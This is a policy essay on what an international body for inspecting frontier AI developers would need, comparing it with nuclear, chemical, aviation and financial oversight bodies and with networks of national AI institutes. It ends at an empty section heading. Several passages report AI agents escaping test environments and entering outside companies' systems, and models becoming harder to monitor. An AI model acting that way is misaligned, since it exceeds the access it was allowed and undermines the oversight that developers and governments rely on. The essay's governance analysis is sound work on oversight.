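# What an Independent International AI Inspection Body Needs to Be Founded and to Last

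## What an international AI inspection body would do

An international AI inspection body would be an organisation, founded by several states, whose staff could examine the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and report to those states on whether the companies keep agreed rules. The nearest existing bodies are a few national AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, largely by agreement with the developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both rely on voluntary arrangements with developers, and that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

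Voluntary arrangements can lapse. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Asked by a reporter how long the new access would last, Britain's AI minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Sexton, in *Check Before Launch*, puts the American institute's budget at $15 million, which he thinks is too small for systematic assessment. Private evaluators do some of the remaining work, but they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which a California legislator quoted in Jefferson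 Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) sees as a possible conflict of interest.

The European Union is an exception. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's paperwork does not settle whether it complies, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can order a company to open: source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the hosting infrastructure, and anything else the company's employees can access. These powers have applied since August 2026, but their practical reach is less certain. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff,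 that it took months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after US export-control orders, and that four EU lawmakers argue the law does not cover models still in development, which the Commission denies. As late as 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting requests for information, along with an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the law is fully enforced and that evaluations follow those requests.

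The Commission also answers to 27 states, which don't include the United States or China. Those two are the main developer states, meaning states with legal authority over frontier AI companies or their data centres. So no body that the main developer states belong to has staff with a right to examine a developer.

International AI inspection became urgent in 2026 because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their developers' test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on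 International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Two days earlier, 22 political leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification.

### Audit, inspection, observation, verification

Writers on AI governance often use these four words interchangeably, but once the words are defined, proposals that sound alike can differ a great deal.

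An audit is a structured check of an organisation's systems, records and practices against stated criteria that ends in a finding. The most familiar example is the yearly check of a company's accounts, which can fail. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. AI auditing is still new. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes a scale of four assurance levels that AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by a former OpenAI policy researcher, helped draw up. Today's limited outside testing is roughly at level 1. Level 4, called "treaty-grade", is strong enough for states to base an agreement on.

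An inspection is a check made by outsiders with direct access to a site, a system, records or staff. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of steam boilers. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of the TÜV testing organisations. A boiler inspector has to see the boiler, whereas an auditor can work entirely from papers that the client hands over.

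Observation means watching an activity without any right to open, test or question. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, the United States and Russia watched each other's forces mainly by satellite and agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain. (The treaties provided for inspections as well.)

Verification is the process of deciding whether a party keeps its commitments, and inspection is one part of it. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors gather evidence, a board of member states judges it, and the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. An AI body could not verify compliance, however good its inspections, unless someone had the authority to draw conclusions from them.

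### One imagined inspection

Suppose twenty states have signed a treaty, including the home state of a large AI company. Most parts of this invented case have a counterpart in some existing regime.

The body's work begins with a rule that no developer may test a frontier model's hacking ability in an environment with a working route to the open internet. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic's systems got out by such a route, which a configuration error had opened. Because treaties bind states, the developer's home state must first pass a law that puts the duty on the company. The body's mandate must cover testing as well as release, since the incidents of 2026 happened before the systems reached customers. The body also needs a definition of "frontier model" exact enough for companies to know whether they are covered, and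 a way to revise it without reopening the treaty.

Every quarter the company files a declaration listing its frontier models, the data centres that run them, the hacking tests it has carried out and the barriers around each test. The body needs a reporting form, secure storage and analysts who can understand the declarations. It also needs sources other than the company, because an honest declaration can still be incomplete. In November the European Commissioner responsible for technology said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said Brussels also believed that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Declarations were incomplete under older regimes too.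 An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. For AI, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to check independently.

In the imagined case, the company declares eleven tests, and records of computer use suggest a twelfth. The body announces a visit. (If another member state had voiced the suspicion and demanded a visit at short notice, this would be a challenge inspection, which the chemical weapons treaty allows.) Inspectors now need a legal right of entry and visas, which a host country can withdraw, as the United States did to Russian inspectors in June 2023 after Russia had stopped inspections on its own soil. They also need to be free of ties to the company. The EU's rules for outside experts cover contracts with any provider over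 at least the previous 12 months. Finally, the body must have settled rules of managed access, which let inspectors answer their question while unrelated secrets stay hidden. Here the inspectors would see the network records of the twelfth test but would not need to see how the company trained the model.

The inspectors then run the test again, and older regimes offer the least help with this step. They have to know that the model in front of them is the one the company used in the spring. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string computed from the file of weights, and any change to the file changes the string. Inspectors can use it to confirm that two files are identical, but not that the company ran that file on the day in question. They also have to rebuild the whole set-up, because what an agent can do depends on the credentials, tools and network access its operators give it. The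 body therefore needs its own tested methods, engineers who can apply them, and guaranteed use of enough computing power. The European Commission has foreseen some of this. It can set minimum speeds for the access it receives, and it can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which matters because a company that sees the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

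If the model does reach an outside server, through a software-update channel that the company had thought harmless, the inspectors write a draft finding and send it to the company for reply. By then the body needs a standard of proof, a procedure for objections, rules on what it may publish, and an official with authority to sign the finding. In EU proceedings that may lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer and may see the documents behind the preliminary findings, with business secrets redacted. Without a procedure of this kind, the first company to receive an adverse finding would challenge how the body reached it instead of disputing its substance.

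The signed report goes to the member states. The rules for who receives it and how they vote have to be set before anyone knows which state the first bad report will concern. The IAEA's board has 35 members. States with advanced nuclear technology are guaranteed 13 seats, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The commissions under the START treaties decided by consensus, so either side could block a conclusion about itself. That may work between two parties who can each withdraw, but in a body of twenty it would give the accused state a veto.

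The body will probably have little power of its own to respond to what its inspectors find. The IAEA can impose nothing itself. It informs its members and the Security Council, and the Council decides on sanctions. The European Commission has far more power. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in the extreme case order a model off the market (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In the imagined case, the home state orders the company to stop its hacking tests until it has closed the channel, and the inspectors return to check. That requires an agreed scale of responses and a government willing to apply it to a company it may regard as a national asset.

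### Founding a body and keeping it at work

The body can be founded before much of this list is in place. Its backers first need sponsor states (states that will found, fund and politically defend it), a legal instrument, a seat state to house the headquarters, a first budget, and the beginnings of a secretariat (the permanent staff, who work under the direction of governments). Accascina proposes starting smaller, with a UN evaluation unit assembled from assets the UN already owns and an invitation to developers to extend to it the agreements they already honour with the British and American governments.

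Once founded, the body must keep securing what it needs to operate. It needs money every year, either from assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, or from gifts. It must retain engineers, though the companies they inspect can pay them more. If it fills the gap with seconded staff, who are still employed by the government or company that lends them, their loyalty will be in question. Its test methods must keep up with new models, and Uuk notes that the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that these are becoming harder to monitor. Above all, the body must keep its access through the first dispute. Two earlier arrangements ran into trouble that was not caused by flaws in their original design. New START, the last of the START treaties, had inspectors, procedures and more than a decade of practice, but Russia still ended the visits, and it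 gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for suspending the treaty. The British institute was three years old and, according to NDTV Profit, the best-funded of its kind when Washington intervened.

### The bodies used for comparison

Most of the evidence on these points comes from seven existing bodies. The table gives the year each one came into existence, which for a treaty body can be later than the year its treaty was signed.

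| Field | Body | Year | Sponsors | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | United States, Soviet Union and other early nuclear states | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it |
| Chemical | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1997 | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapon stocks, their destruction, and chemical plants |
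| Nuclear test | Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | 1996 | States that signed the test-ban treaty | Seismic, acoustic and radioactive traces of explosions |
| Sinai ceasefire | Multinational Force and Observers | 1981 | Egypt, Israel and the United States | Troops and weapons in the treaty's zones |
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | 1947 | States that met in Chicago in 1944 at US invitation | National systems for overseeing air safety |
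| Anti-doping | World Anti-Doping Agency | 1999 | International Olympic Committee and governments | Anti-doping programmes and laboratories |
| Financial audit | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | 2002 | United States | Firms that audit companies listed in the US, foreign firms included |

The last three bodies in the table mostly check organizations and people who check others, namely national aviation authorities, doping laboratories and accountants. Whether an AI body should do this or inspect sites directly, as weapons inspectors do when they open a depot, is among the main disputes in the field. The audit board is also a national body, but the table includes it because its inspectors work abroad.

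### How far the comparisons carry

Seven is a small sample, and its members are not independent of one another. Wasil and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons organisation was modelled on the IAEA. A feature the two share may therefore be there only because the drafters of the second copied it from the first.

Inspection bodies that failed or never opened are also easy to overlook, because they lack the archives, budgets and historians of those that lasted. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the United States rejected one proposal to add verification, partly out of concern for proprietary information. Accascina finds encouragement in the IAEA, which went from an apparently hopeless position in 1953 to a working agency in 1957. But the United States had already proposed an international atomic authority with inspection powers in 1946, and the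 proposal failed after the Soviet Union opposed it. The precedent looks much less encouraging when measured from 1946. A list of survivors also misleads about why they succeeded. A great power backed both the 1946 attempt and the later one, so such backing cannot be the whole explanation.

Frontier models are also harder to inspect than missiles. Missiles can be counted, and under the first START treaty inspectors stood at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to hold one. A frontier model is a file that its owner can copy, and nobody can recall the copies once they have left the owner's control. A UN Today article carries the sceptical conclusion that verification is "close to impossible" for a technology so hard to define, measure and monitor. That may be nearly right for the behaviour of models at present, but it is too strong for the hardware. Data centres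 are large, fixed and use a lot of power, so the arms-control precedents apply to them fairly well. The precedents are most useful on matters that have little to do with the object inspected, such as who pays, who appoints the director and who can refuse a visit. They are least useful on timing. According to the same article, aviation rules developed over decades, while rules for frontier AI must be developed within a few years at best.

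## The case for a treaty agency with its own inspectors

Governments that distrust each other have little reason to believe each other's auditors. If an American institute tested an American model and found nothing wrong, Chinese officials could suspect that the US government had told the institute what to find or given it a less dangerous version of the model. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese institute. Even if both institutes were honest, neither government could confirm that the other's was, so each would have to allow for cheating, most easily by letting its own companies develop AI faster.

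Supporters of a treaty agency want a permanent inspectorate that no single government controls, with staff from several countries who examine every frontier developer under the same rules. The common rules matter about as much as the neutral staff, because a state that imposes costly tests on its own companies needs to know that other states aren't undercutting it. When a suspicion arises, the agency would already have years of declarations on file and inspectors who know the sites, so governments would not have to negotiate during a crisis over who the inspectors should be.

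A treaty agency would have few developers to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. He notes that their supply chain is also narrow, with one to three companies carrying out many of its steps, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

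### What leaders and scientists have asked for

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" go back to 2023, when academics, companies, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General all made them. Belfield admits that nobody had a substantive proposal at the time. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a later statement in which scientists from East and West asked for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. Such a forum for existing authorities would not need inspectors. Heads of government took up the subject in autumn 2026.

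Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their call for global oversight of frontier AI models on 21 September. In the third clause of the text, which is not binding, the signatories ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The version that the President of the Republic of Finland published that day has 22 signatories: 21 national politicians from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the EU. The list was open for more names, and PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)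 reported more than 30 leaders by 30 October. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

An institution could "enable verification" without employing inspectors, by publishing test methods or approving private evaluators. The leaders do ask companies to give outsiders "sufficient access to assess risks", but these "qualified evaluators" could work for anyone. The passage about thresholds comes closer to calling for an inspectorate, because someone would have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold before the states could meet about it. The leaders don't specify who would do this or what the thresholds are.

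On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about models that break out of their test environments. They want an international body to standardise containment and record failures. Developers would report every containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They also want frontier models kept off outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Such a register depends on companies reporting their own failures, and self-reporting has already left the European Commission with an incomplete picture.

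The scientists concede that better security practice would have prevented some of the breaches. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling these breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Their view is fairly close to that of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign, and who regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. The concession doesn't weaken the case for inspection, because careless engineering is probably easier for an inspector to find than a dangerous tendency in a model.

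At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" among the framework's contents, but no inspectorate. Guterres also said he was not assuming a one-size-fits-all model and wanted countries to make assessments that others could compare, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). A network of national institutes could produce such assessments at least as well as a central agency.

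The summit produced little that is binding. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he asked for.

Canada's government has come nearest to proposing a body that examines models itself. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said governments needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). But Prime Minister Mark Carney's model for it is the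 Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. None of these people asked for international inspectors with a right to enter a company, though scholars have.

### The scholars' blueprints

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describes four possible institutions. Three of them would be a scientific commission like the UN's climate panel, a body that spreads access to frontier AI, and a joint safety research project. Inspectors would belong to the fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards and help governments apply them. It might also check compliance through audits and evaluations that lead to certificates or licences, and it might control inputs such as chips. States could run it alone or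 with companies and civil society, and it could check compliance itself or with industry groups.

In a grid matching functions to purposes, Ho and colleagues mark compliance monitoring as "maybe" for making AI development safe in general and "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Yet in a footnote they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. On their account, then, states most need inspectors where they are least likely to admit them, although they think that great powers could come to share an interest in safety and that a regime for smaller rivalries may be feasible.

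The organisation would also need members, and Ho and colleagues list the lack of incentives to join among its main problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that a share in frontier AI could persuade states to take part. Another main problem they list is keeping standards up to date as risks change quickly.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have the IAEA's three tasks: writing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. It would not try to stop frontier AI. Spreading the benefits would give states without AI companies a reason to join, and many of them want that help. The Bridgetown summit ended with a call for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the same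 task could give the agency an interest in the growth of the industry it inspects.

Belfield's plan starts with national law. Governments would require companies to notify them of any training run above a threshold of computing power, usually 10²⁶ operations over the whole run. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger because they often learn what a model can do only after training. As the risks grew, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment before training, protect the model against theft, open large data centres to audit, and pass independent tests before release. The agency would make these national systems consistent with one another and oversee them.

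It would grow in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test a new generation of models. Belfield expected this in 2025, with GPT-5 and its contemporaries.
2. The institutes build a network to share data and test together. Once they agree on the best procedure for some kind of test and all adopt it at home, they have in effect written an international standard.
3. The international AI summits agree on risk thresholds and on what should happen when a model reaches one. A permanent secretariat would help here, since each host government has had to supply its own.
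4. Monitoring begins with simple checks. Staff see whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and compare them with the law and with the institutes' findings. Engineers try out remote checks on chips.
5. Inspectors enter data centres to make sure that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

Inspectors therefore come last, even in a plan modeled on the IAEA. Belfield defends the slow start by pointing to the IAEA's history. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. He accepts that the nuclear regime took decades to build. The framework that Guterres wants within a year would roughly correspond to the third phase.

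In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, as the civil aviation body does. Belfield's agency differs mainly in that it would monitor companies and their computing clusters directly, and might inspect them, though he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

States also have to agree broadly that the danger is real. In 2023, critics of the nuclear analogy said that governments broadly agreed about the danger of the bomb when they founded the IAEA, but did not agree about AI. Belfield replied that testing would supply the evidence. The events of 2026 partly support his view, since the leaders who signed the September call cited systems that had escaped their safeguards. But that evidence came from accidents rather than testing, and it did not persuade Washington or Beijing to sign.

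Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to make states submit to the agency. A state could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This would put real pressure on importers but very little on the United States, which is home to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and, together with Japan and the Netherlands, already restricts sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

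The plan also faces a difficulty with China. The agency would grow out of a network that began with the United States, nine of its allies and partners, and the EU, and the chip agreement would extend export controls that the United States already aims at China. Chinese officials could reasonably see the agency as their rival's auditors under a new name, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. The larger AI summits, in which China has taken part productively, might be a better starting point. But Belfield notes that governments have been able to advance more detailed agreements in the summits' second, smaller track for US allies.

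All of this assumes, as Belfield states openly, that frontier models will keep needing more computing power. When critics object that software is too intangible to inspect, he points to the training run, which by 2030 could take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, broke the link between computing power and ability. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. To the extent that the saving comes from better algorithms, the later developer also uses fewer operations and may stay below the threshold.

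The break-in at Hugging Face raises a different problem, because it happened while OpenAI was testing a model it had already trained. Inspectors who monitor computing power are well placed to find a secret training run, but during that test they would have seen only a busy data centre. The scientists who signed the October letter were worried about this kind of failure. To address their concern, an agency would need rules on test environments, and inspectors who understand such environments, well before Belfield's fifth phase.

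*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a more recent draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes much further. It would have states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks, including human extinction. People could keep using today's safe applications. Governments would first have to accept that the danger justifies stopping, which is much harder than agreeing on standards. A halt is also harder to inspect. Belfield's inspectors would mostly visit developers already known to the authorities, but inspectors enforcing a halt would have to search for undeclared ones, because a single hidden project could defeat the treaty's purpose.

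### Does distrust require a common inspectorate?

Taken alone, states' distrust of each other's auditors is a better argument for mutual inspection than for an agency, though supporters of an agency use it to argue for a common inspector. A government that distrusts its rival's auditors can ask to send its own, as Washington and Moscow did under the START treaties. It will normally trust those inspectors more than an international team, because it chose and trained them and they report to nobody else. An international team may include the rival's nationals, and the rival may have a vote on the board that reads the team's report.

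Inspection by national teams works less well when many states are interested. Suppose twenty states join a treaty and two of them have frontier companies. If every member inspects for itself, each of the two must receive nineteen national teams. If only the two rivals inspect each other, the other eighteen have to trust the rivals' reports. Most of the eighteen could not assemble a competent team. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

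These states are still exposed to the risks. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at the summit that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. A country like Barbados can't inspect an American or Chinese company by itself, so its only realistic option is an inspectorate shared with other countries.

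Secrecy complicates the choice between an agency's inspectors and a rival government's. An AI inspector with access to source code or model weights could carry away the technology itself, whereas a missile inspector who counts launchers learns little about how to build one. A company therefore has strong reasons to refuse engineers from a rival government. Neutral inspectors may not be safer, because an agency of twenty states would recruit from all of them, and a leak could go to any of them. Belfield acknowledges the problem and wants pilot projects to find inspection procedures that reveal no secrets. If those projects succeeded, however, a rival's inspectors could use the same procedures as safely as an agency's could, and secrecy would no longer be a reason to prefer the agency.

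Third parties are more likely to believe an agency than a single state. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, recounts how IAEA inspectors investigated Iran's secret nuclear work after it was exposed, found Iran in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations, and a deal with extensive IAEA inspections took effect in 2016. An accusation from Washington alone would probably have carried less weight with other governments. But the United States, the most powerful state involved, left the deal in 2018, partly because it considered the inspection arrangements inadequate. Other governments went on supporting the deal, so the common inspectorate had satisfied them.

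The chemical weapons organisation may be a closer precedent, since it can send inspectors to any member state and launch a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. Its difficulties have come after the inspection, when states vote on what to do. In 2021 the organisation suspended Syria's privileges for violating the convention, but Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked stricter measures there. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil noted that November that the organisation had not opened an official investigation. An AI agency that sent its findings to the Security Council would face a harder version of this problem, because the United States and China both have vetoes there.

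Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having because they give governments reliable information in a dispute, even though powerful states decide what happens next. This is a more modest case than supporters of an agency usually make. The United States and China could check on each other without an agency. It would mainly serve states that have no frontier companies, and it would depend on the United States and China, which do have them, to let its inspectors in.

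## The case for linking national institutes and accredited auditors

The main alternative to a treaty agency is to leave inspections to the national AI institutes and private evaluators that developers already give access to. Governments would only need to find a way to accept one another's results.

Civil aviation has long worked like this. An aircraft registered in Brazil can land in Lisbon even if no Portuguese inspector has examined it. Members of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country meets the treaty's minimum standards.

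Public and private organisations already test AI models. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that works with unreleased models, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of people, taking engineers away from organisations that already have access to models.

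Relying on national institutes also keeps secrets within each country, since institute staff can hold security clearances and no foreigner has to see a model's weights. When a model does badly on a test, the government that gets the result has legal authority over the company, which an international secretariat would lack. Willing governments can also start without waiting for the others.

In the fullest version of the design, private auditors examine companies, while national institutes run the most sensitive tests and supervise the auditors. An international body checks whether each country's system works. Governments could build any of these parts without the others, and they have made the most progress on the institutes.

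### The network of national institutes

Ten testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists them as those of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is a fair description because the members work on test methods and do not supervise anyone.

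In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model and compare their results. They began with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they could all access because anyone can download its weights. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent information. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

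A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member except the United States as a participant. The network published the third exercise, on agents, at a meeting in Vancouver. According to the European Commission, the exercise covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

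Small differences in method affect whether one country can accept another's results. Suppose the British institute gives a model good tools and twenty attempts at a hacking task, while the Japanese institute gives it poor tools and one attempt. Britain reports that the model is dangerous and Japan reports that it is harmless, though both tested it honestly.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this problem by recommending that evaluators always score answers by the same rules. It says they may vary the prompts and settings to find the most a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's abilities. They should also record each change and its effect. A foreign government would therefore have to study the record of a test as well as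 the score.

The guide covers only tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out the special problems of testing agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although shared approaches to interpretation were one of the members' four aims in 2024. Agents caused the incidents of 2026, so the guide offers limited help with the failures that now worry governments most. Members will give agents particular attention in their next guides, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

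How much an institute should publish is also unsettled. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or that could end up in a model's training data. A sceptical government would often want to check those details most.

After two years, the network's members share some methods, but no rule requires them to accept one another's findings. The network also gives nobody a right of access to a model, so it could not protect Britain's institute when the US government asked companies to withhold their models.

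### Certifying states instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would supply the missing rule. Countries would agree on minimum standards for regulating AI developers. The organisation would then audit each country's regulation and certify the countries that meet the standards, but it would not certify companies or models.

Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation might make both measures a condition of certification. The international auditors would work in ministries and regulators' offices, so an American laboratory would deal only with American officials.

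The model for this is the safety audit programme of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began in 1999, half a century after ICAO was founded. Its auditors examine states' oversight systems, not airlines. They review eight elements of each system, including laws, technical staff, licensing and the handling of known safety problems, and calculate what share of ICAO's requirements the state has implemented. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* describes a cycle in which ICAO monitors states through an online system, audits them, and later checks whether they have corrected the faults.

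A fairly small staff can audit most of the world's states. ICAO (2025) lists 114 auditors and subject experts and 187 audited states. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO carried out 81 activities, including 15 missions to validate corrections. Nigeria had a similar mission in April 2026, and its score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

The overall results are less impressive. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* gives the global average score as 69 per cent, and only 86 of the 187 audited states have reached 75 per cent. States have a reason to improve, because others can act on a poor record. The EU, for example, bans airlines from countries whose oversight it considers inadequate. The International Maritime Organization audits its members in a similar way. It has completed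 its first cycle and will begin the second in July 2027.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has officials from other countries rate each state on whether its laws match the task force's 40 recommendations, and separately on 11 measures of whether those laws work. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards. In a 2022 review, the task force found that 76 per cent of countries had put the recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to make the laws effective. States with serious gaps go on a public "grey list". Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. An AI certifier would need to rate both a country's laws and how well they work, since a country can copy another's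 AI law in a few months without employing anyone able to test a model.

A certifier also needs an agreed standard, which AI regulation does not yet have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares twenty jurisdictions outside the leading AI powers and finds that almost all address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the models they regulate, fifteen of them by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Two governments can agree on a single numerical threshold, but when they use descriptions, each regulator decides which models fit, and the two may never discover that they disagree.

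The United States is the hardest case for a certifier. The document that President Trump unveiled with AI executives in September relies on voluntary steps, so a certifier would find little federal regulation to assess. If it refused the United States a certificate, the other members would have to stop buying American AI products, and few could do without them. The aviation and finance reviews put most pressure on states that need other countries' airports or banks, but in AI, most of the world needs products from the states that the certifier would most want to influence.

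Certification is also slow. Nearly three years passed between Nigeria's audit and the validation mission, and a frontier company can release several generations of models in that time. A certificate would show that a country has a competent regulator, but somebody else would still have to examine the models.

### Private auditors and the four levels of assurance

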